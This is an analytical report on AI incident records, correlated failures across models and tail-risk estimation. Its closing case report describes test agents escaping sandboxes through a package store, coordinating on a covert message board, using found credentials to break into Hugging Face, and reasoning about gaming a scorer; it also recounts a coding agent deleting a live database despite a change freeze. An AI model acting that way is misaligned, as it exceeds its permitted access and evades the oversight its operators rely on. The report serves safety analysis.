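An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one event or many. In the spring of 2026, delivery robots from two companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and the database has an entry for each crash. The automated moderation system at the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, but the bans share a single entry, so counting entries gives the two crashes twice the weight of all the bans.

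The database's editors discuss this problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues). One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when it began or ended, and an editor could count it as one incident or as one for each family. For failures that a widely used system repeats, the editors proposed a category called "variants", meaning incidents that share a cause, a system and a type of harm with a known incident. Sidhu and colleagues still list how to count repeated failures as an open problem.

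If editors merge 50 failures of one model into a single incident, an analyst can't see that one fault reached 50 victims, which is the kind of accumulation insurers worry about. If they enter the failures separately without linking them, the 50 failures look independent. Either method would work if each entry identified the shared model and the number of people affected.

### The missing denominator

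An accident rate needs a denominator, such as the reactor-years that nuclear analysts use. None of the five collections includes one. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble during the period the 487 registry records cover.

Growth in the number of incidents is therefore hard to interpret. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling estimated in 2026 that reported incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on which of four databases he used. At those rates, the number doubles every 1.4 to 2.7 years or so. Eling warned against reading these figures as estimates of losses, because they also reflect reporting habits, wider adoption of AI and changes in what the databases cover. If AI use had doubled each year, even his highest growth rate would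 mean an annual fall of almost a fifth in reported incidents per use.

News coverage also affects which incidents enter the records. Atherton's batch for May to July 2026 has 148 new entries, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Reports of AI-generated election videos had led him to search the local press and work backwards. The search was useful because few people outside Kosovo had noticed these cases, but he cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching. The new entries also include events from as early as 2020, so the date of entry is a poor guide to when the harm occurred.

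The agent registry has a similar bias. Its main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm. Many of the rest came from security researchers, who look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. The share of records with real harm rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

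This bias can also exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm. In the registry, 8% of records about AI assistants involve real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. But researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve a victim, account for 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares involving real harm became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

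The same caution applies to Eling's finding that, in the OECD data, physical harm was more than twice as common in systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. Oversight may prevent injuries, but self-driving cars could also explain part of the difference, because they operate without oversight and can hit people, which a supervised text generator can't do.

### Causes that a language model inferred

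Composing scenarios requires knowing what caused each failure, but causes are the weakest part of the records. In the AI Incident Database, annotators can label an incident's technical causes and mark each one as "known" or "potential". When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database, only 188 of its more than 750 incidents had these labels. Krawczyk and colleagues found that annotators still filled in the optional fields inconsistently.

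Language models can label records much faster. Mylius (2024) demonstrated this in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, a four-week course project, by having a language model read incident reports and infer possible causes of the kind an engineer would place in a fault tree. He also proposed pooling the results across many incidents. His later tool, which became the MIT tracker, sends each incident to a model twice, first for a summary, the harms, the type of risk and a broad cause, and then for the severity of each harm. The second request is separate and includes only structured facts about the harm because commentary in the original articles had distorted some ratings.

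*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. MIT now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts, although the supporting article has yet to appear. MIT still advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative. The OECD monitor also uses a model, and labels its reasons for classing an event as an incident "AI generated".

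An invented cause harms composition more than a wrong severity rating does. Suppose 1,000 reports describe deleted files and none mentions the agent's permissions or any alert. A language model that has read about many such accidents might wrongly add "excessive permissions" to one report in ten and "ignored alert" to one in ten. If these errors are independent, about ten reports will appear to contain both faults. The number will probably be higher, because a model that guesses at one field is likely to guess at the next. Recombination software that gives full credit to any pair of faults seen once would then treat the invented pair as a precedent.

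Li and colleagues avoided this by reading the reports themselves. Two of them coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, marked every failure that contributed to each one, and resolved disagreements by discussion. Their data are closer to what an analyst needs because they show which failures occurred in the same incident. But when a report left unclear whether anyone was harmed, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the advice was wrong. Some of the harms in their data are therefore already downward counterfactuals, and an analyst who made these cases worse again would exaggerate the harm a second time.

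### Testing an escalation rule on ten incidents

Some dangers become visible only when someone puts several minor incidents side by side. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. The assessor asks, in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
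2. Does it fall within the rules' scope?
3. Is it on a short list that requires immediate escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country with effects in others?
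8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Under the rules, five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three were discarded. Gomez and colleagues concluded that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part.

The fourth criterion matters most for combinations. At its peak, the image generator in the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour. Each image might rate a severity of two or three out of five, but assessed together they rated four or five, enough for escalation. But elsewhere in the paper, when the assessors apply the scale's numerical definitions, the same incident does not reach level four in any single category. The rating evidently depended heavily on the assessors' judgement, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might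 have decided differently.

One reason people miss patterns is that each developer sees only its own users. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its own model. The two companies measured overlapping but different things, so nobody can add their figures together. Shared definitions and pooled data would help.

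Gomez and colleagues concluded that even complete access to every developer's data would not have revealed the other pattern, a set of influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and external auditors of chatbots uncovered the connection using evidence from outside the AI systems.

The fourth criterion may also miss the faults that make up a composed scenario, because it groups incidents that share a root cause. The invented company's overstepping agent, broad key and dead mailbox may not share one. In that case, if three firms each reported one of these faults, the criterion would not group the reports. Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents that were already well known, so their study can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise.

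### What clustering does to a sample

A shared cause also reduces how much a large number of records can show. Suppose a company tests an agent 450 times and sees no dangerous failure. The runs come in 50 groups of nine, and all the runs in a group use the same model and configuration. If one run in a group would fail, the others are likely to fail too. Let the correlation between runs in the same group be 0.5. With n runs in total, m runs per group and a correlation of ρ,

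effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 450 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 90

The 450 runs provide roughly as much information as 90 independent runs would, because averaging tends to cancel out chance differences between independent runs but does not cancel out failures that occur together.

This changes the upper bound the company can claim on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. The bound is about 0.7% with 450 independent runs and about 3.3% with 90, which is nearly five times as high.

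Running the same tests more often would barely help. With 900 runs in each of the 50 groups, the company would have 45,000 runs, but an effective sample of only about 100. It would need to test more configurations to do better. If it tried 450 unrelated configurations once each, it could claim the 0.7% figure.

The company has to assume a value for the correlation because none of the 450 runs failed, so the results contain no information about whether failures cluster. The bound is 0.7% with a correlation of zero and about 6% with a correlation of one. Evidence for a value in between has to come from other tests in which some runs failed.

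Even for a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample of 90 is a cautious approximation. It fits a case in which most groups are safe and about five of the nine runs fail in each bad group. In the beta-binomial, another common model, each group has its own failure rate and many bad groups have only one or two failures. Bad groups are then more numerous and harder to miss, so the bound is about 2.1%.

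Incident records cluster as well. If the agent registry's 336 records were independent, the 95% interval around the 24% share with real harm would be 20% to 29%. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the interval by drawing whole websites at random, keeping together all records first published on the same site, and it widened to 15% to 38%. About 50 independent records would give an interval that wide. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because records on different websites can come from the same campaign or research team. Several incidents in 2026 also involved the same test contractor, so an analyst should not count them as independent either.

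### Extrapolating into the tail

Insurers and engineers have a standard method for estimating events larger than any on record. Extreme value theory deals with the largest values in a set of data, and one of its main results is that, for a wide range of distributions, the losses above a high enough threshold follow approximately the same formula. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(loss exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

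Here u is the threshold and y is the amount above it. The scale σ sets the unit of measurement. The shape ξ determines how quickly large losses become rare, with a higher ξ meaning a heavier tail.

Suppose the threshold u and the scale σ are both $100,000, so a loss 100 scale units above the threshold is $10.1 million. With a shape of 0.5, the probability that a loss over the threshold exceeds this amount is (1 + 50)^(−2), or about 0.0004. With a shape of 1, it is (1 + 100)^(−1), or about 0.01. If 50 losses a year pass the threshold, a loss of this size would occur about once in 52 years with a shape of 0.5 and about once in two years with a shape of 1. With a shape of 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, so the price of full insurance cannot be calculated.

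To find out which shape is right, the analyst can fit the formula to losses that have occurred. Suppose there are 30 above the threshold:

| Scale units above the threshold | Expected losses beyond this point, shape 0.5 | Expected losses beyond this point, shape 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The two shapes predict almost the same number of moderate losses. For larger losses, their predictions differ by two or three cases, which could easily be due to chance. At 100 units, where the answer matters most, the analyst will probably see no losses under either shape. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For 30 losses and a true shape of 0.5, that is 0.27, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to just over 1. This interval includes both candidate shapes, as well as a tail so thin that a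 $10 million loss would practically never happen. (At a shape of 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the probability at 100 units is below 10⁻⁴³.) If the 30 losses cluster, the interval is wider.

Analysts of AI incidents can seldom get even this far, because incident collections rarely record the size of a loss. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their main analysis because too few sources reported them. The MIT tracker scores severity in levels, and Mylius does not treat a level of physical harm as equivalent to the same level of financial harm. Analysts can use these scores to rank incidents within a category, but they can't fit a curve for dollar losses to them.

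A much larger sample would not solve the problem of new mechanisms, because the formula assumes that future large losses will come from the same process as past ones. With 10,000 recorded losses in which agents deleted the files of one company at a time, an analyst could estimate the shape of that tail quite precisely. But if a developer then sent a faulty update to every agent at once, the loss would come from a process not represented in those records. The fitted formula might give it a tiny probability, and a narrow confidence interval would make that estimate more misleading.

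A mechanism can exist and still be absent from the data. If one incident in 1,000 involves a shared update of this kind, a collection of 200 incidents has an 82% chance of containing none. In that case, writing down how the update could spread provides information that no calculation on the 200 records could.

### Records that suffice for finding combinations

One well-documented incident can show that a combination of faults is possible. The agent registry includes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent had access to the database and could issue several damaging commands without approval for each one. These faults resemble two of the three in the invented example, an agent that oversteps its instructions and access that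 is too broad. They occurred together in this case, but the record can't show how often they do.

Duplicates and media bias also matter less for finding combinations than for estimating rates. If ten newspapers cover the same fault, the analyst still has one fault to work with. Faults that never reach the news are a bigger problem. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report safeguards that worked, so a record is much less likely to exist when an agent oversteps but is stopped by a key with narrow permissions than when it causes damage.

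The registry has helped show what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents in which an attacker always hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But 92 of the registry's incidents involved no attacker, and 87 of these caused real harm, for example through destructive commands or unwanted publication. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would not have examined this kind of failure. The comparison needs no denominator because it concerns only which mechanisms exist.

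The registry also labels records with one or more of ten standard mechanisms, such as misuse of a tool or abuse of access rights. Of the 451 records that fit the scheme, 350 have more than one label. An analyst could start with these, but having several labels doesn't mean an accident had several independent faults. The categories overlap, so a single act can have two labels, and many of the labels were assigned by fixed rules.

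For building event trees, the largest gap in the records is information about safeguards. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how any control performed, and the registry has no information on the agent's level of tool access for any of them. Kumar and colleagues rightly mark these fields as unknown, since readers could otherwise assume that there was no safeguard and underestimate how many further failures the accident required.

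Investigators could fill much of this gap with better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into those within the system, those in its surroundings (such as hidden instructions in a web page), and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). It recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools so that investigators can tell these causes apart. A draft of the European Union's code of practice required companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident, but officials had not yet explained how to carry out the analysis.

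Composing scenarios would need a few more fields, and estimating their probability would need two that are much harder to obtain:

| Field | What an analyst could do with it |
|---|---|
| Activity log with times | Put the steps in order and find faults that overlapped |
| The agent's permissions and tools | Work out how far the same mistake could have spread |
| Each safeguard and whether it worked | Fill in the forks of an event tree |
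| Model version, configuration and supplier | Identify failures with a common cause |
| Number of similar tasks, including uneventful ones | Turn a count of failures into a rate |
| Loss in money, hours or deleted records | Estimate the tail |

A company could supply the first four after a single incident, but the number of uneventful tasks would require every company that runs agents to keep counting when nothing had gone wrong. Developers already have most of this information, though Gomez and colleagues point out that they also have the least incentive to report it.

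## Experiments: whether AI faults occur together

Incident records mostly leave out the tasks that went well, so they can't show how often two faults occur together. In an experiment, researchers set every task and count all the outcomes, so they can compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the faults were independent. The classic experiment of this kind predates language models and used human programmers.

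### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

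Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to authorise a missile launch. Every version passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

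The students had shared no code, but some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this older idea to one AI system that writes code and another that checks it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Then

P(mistake gets through) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

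Suppose that on nine tasks in ten, the writer's chance of making a mistake and the checker's chance of missing it are both 0.1%, and that on the tenth, a hard one, both are 9.1%. Each system then fails 1% of the time on average. If the failures were independent, a mistake would get through on 1 task in 10,000, but here the figure is about 8 in 10,000, nearly all of them on hard tasks. Using the same model for both could raise the covariance further, because a checker with the same training may rate the writer's mistakes as plausible.

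### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification and 15 worked examples to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran on 23 models between them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pairing of agent and model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests.

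In the main test of one million inputs, 27 programs made no errors, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the 115 or so expected if failures were independent. This ratio understates the dependence between failures, because the worst program failed so often that about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio ranged from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal.

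The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two programs both failed on the other 10. Sixteen of the 18 failed only on those 419 inputs, so whenever one of them failed, the other 15 did too. If two programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, both would fail on about 1 input in 5.7 million. The 18 included programs from different agents and in all three languages.

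The cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs should have found the smallest circle that covers the points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a nearly equilateral triangle, the two circles are the same. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through all three points can be much larger than the smallest one that covers them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. A smaller group of failures, in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from an ambiguous rule about angles. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake looks like an ordinary error that many models happen to make.

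Majority voting still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible trios. No failures occurred in 56% of single programs and 68% of trios. But more than half of the single-program average came from the one very bad program, which any two correct programs can outvote. If the programs had failed independently, the trios would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million. Nearly a third of the trios contained at least two of the 18 programs with the circle mistake, so voting couldn't correct that mistake in those trios.

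All 11 Codex programs that passed the screening were free of errors in the main test, so any one of them would have been better than the average trio, though nobody could have known that in advance. The experiment also covers only one specification, which people have written about for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it in training.

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used many more tasks. It had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain in reliability expected if the programs had failed independently, or 24% when one model had written all five. Using different models reduced the overlap in failures more than using different languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

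Nogueira and colleagues also compared ordinary tests with edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Edge cases matter for composing scenarios because severe accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions. The average score for overlapping failures rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases, and the team concluded that failures become more aligned in difficult conditions. But the maximum score depends on the number of tests. Two programs that failed exactly the same tests would score 3 on the ten ordinary tests for each problem and about 4.4 on 20.6 edge cases, the average number per problem. Most of the rise may therefore come from the larger number of tests.

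### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem outside programming. They used hundreds of models' answers to the multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, considered only the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
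|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The baseline in the last column is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that models which miss a question give its three wrong answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent models would give the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, close to the figure for Helm. The question itself would cause that agreement, but the effect on a company that relies on a vote would be the same, since both models would vote for the same wrong answer.

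Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information. More accurate models also agreed more often. On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was about 13 points higher, a much larger effect than that of a shared company. On Hugging Face it was only 5 points higher. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

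For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

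The concern behind this simulation is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model, or on models with shared components, and so make the same mistakes. Insurers worry about this as a form of accumulation. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), shows mathematically why training more models doesn't always help. If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of containing nobody from it. Ten models trained on such a sample may all misjudge the group's members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. With a sample of 10,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from errors caused by randomness in training, which retraining on the same data can sometimes fix. Their proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but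 the same reasoning suggests that two monitors could both miss an attack absent from their shared training data.

### Forecasting errors that share an outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher correlations. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right. The average correlation was 0.77 before the removal and 0.78 after it.

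The calculation has a more serious problem. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions and each writes down a random number between 0 and 1. If half the answers are yes, the variance of the outcome is 1/4 and the variance of each person's guesses is 1/12, so

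correlation of their errors = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two independent guessers would therefore score about as high as Spiro's models. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove this effect. (Kim and colleagues' résumé analysis has a similar weakness, because they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.) The better evidence for a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

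### Which differences between models matter

If different company names don't guarantee different failures, an engineer choosing an agent and a monitor needs another way to tell how different two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared two measures on 38 models. They first collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts. One measure, semantic distance, is the difference in meaning between two models' answers. The other comes from file compression. A compression program stores repeated patterns only once, so if two texts share many patterns, they take up less space together than separately. With C for compressed size,

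distance = (C(both texts together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

For example, if each text compresses to 100 bytes and the two together to 150, the distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters of every answer and compressed the results, to remove the part of the distance that depends only on which characters a model uses and leave the part that depends on their order.

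They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. To correct for wrong answers that many models choose, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often any two models would agree on each question.

Pairs that were further apart on the compression measure had fewer failures in common. After controlling for accuracy and semantic distance, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four. Semantic distance had almost no relationship with shared failure (−0.019) when the compression measure was not controlled for.

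The correlation of −0.216 is real but weak, explaining about 5% of the variation in ranks. The most similar fifth of pairs scored 0.167 for excess shared failure, where 0 means chance. The most different fifth scored 0.086, so even these pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system safer. An engineer could use the measure to shortlist pairs of models, but would still have to test whether they fail together on the actual task.

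### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

All these experiments involve errors that are common enough to count. A dangerous behaviour may never appear in a test of 1,000 prompts but still appear often once the model answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate this risk in advance.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so researchers can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful response without waiting for one to occur. This probability is tiny for most prompts, but the highest probability in a set of prompts rises as the set grows. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability often shrinks in magnitude by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold.

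Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful response with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set and extrapolated from it.

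Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had larger errors and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. The new method also had smaller errors in forecasting how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues note that such answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

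The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while a real deployment may go much further. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but an attacker has good reason to send different ones. Ten values are very few for fitting any tail.

Later work has extended the approach without directly replicating it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and to 74% at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. To reduce the sampling needed, the team altered the model to make harmful answers more common, then corrected mathematically for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording could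 change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare behaviour in stages. For extremely long responses, for example, they selected the prompts that produced the longest responses, generated similar prompts and repeated the process. The chain rule let them multiply the stages' probabilities, so four stages that each keep one prompt in ten reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate, but their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities don't apply to ordinary use.

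Each of these studies estimates the frequency of one kind of fault. Using the method of Jones and colleagues, the invented company might learn that its agent will overstep about once in a million tasks, but it still wouldn't know whether the monitor would be working when that happened. It could try to forecast the combination by counting only the runs in which the agent oversteps and the monitor misses it, but none of these teams tested such a forecast.

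### From wrong answers to failed safeguards

An analyst who assumes that two AI components fail independently now has to justify that assumption. The coding experiments are the strongest evidence against it, because they counted joint failures directly and the overlap was large even across companies and programming languages.

These experiments do not provide a number for the company's event tree. The 60% agreement on Helm is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The event tree needs the chance that the monitor fails when the access check has failed, so 60% would be the wrong value for β, the fraction of failures due to a common cause. The company's safeguards also differ in kind. An access check is ordinary code that compares a folder's name with a list, and it shares no training data with the agent. Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence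 for the kinds of fault they cover.

A correlation among ordinary errors also does not determine how often failures coincide in the tail, just as it did not for the two copulas. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test the same software fail together across all three roles.

Ghanem proposes a test that would come closer. Engineers compare how often a checker misses the writer's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted from another source. If it misses the writer's mistakes more often, the two systems' failures are correlated. The company could run a similar test on its safeguards in sequence. Of 10,000 varied attempts to reach the live database, about 100 would get past the access check. If the safeguards were independent, the monitor would miss about one of those 100. If β were one tenth, it would miss about 11, a difference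 large enough to notice. The company would need many more attempts to test the rate limiter, because so few would reach it.

The result would hold only for the conditions tested. If the shared configuration file was correct during the test, even a million attempts would not reveal what happens when the customer database is missing from it. To find out, the engineers would have to delete the database's line and run the test again, so someone must already have thought of the fault.

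## Case reports: AI incidents of 2026 in which several faults combined

Real incidents can involve faults that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did and how they reasoned.

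### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software through a particular weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, provided so that they could install tools. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

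On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and noticed that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

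Agents got back on the internet just after midnight through another flaw, and by the following evening they had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Within another 13 hours, agents had administrative access to several clusters of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

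About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues say they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, but they believed the scorer would read their logs and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flag. A false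 belief therefore helped cause the breach, and no incident database has a field for recording this kind of cause.

Neither report shows anyone at OpenAI deliberately stopping the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect an external process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert only on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own systems. Staff connected this attack to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

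The main factor that limited the damage may have been accidental, and an analyst drawing an event tree would have no basis for estimating how often it would happen again. A downward counterfactual in which those agents kept running for the rest of the weekend requires no further fault.

The evidence has gaps. The outside researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. Nearly all their data date from 7 July or later, so the account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them in those months.

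### Failures that shared a cause

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. That sounds like one of Paté-Cornell's perfect storms, although several of the failures made others more likely.

The package store was the clearest common cause. One safeguard was supposed to keep the agents apart and another to keep them off the internet, and both failed through the store. This made it a single point of failure, like the invented company's configuration file.

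Impossible tasks were also closely linked to the misbehaviour. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Comparing the rates for the two groups gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

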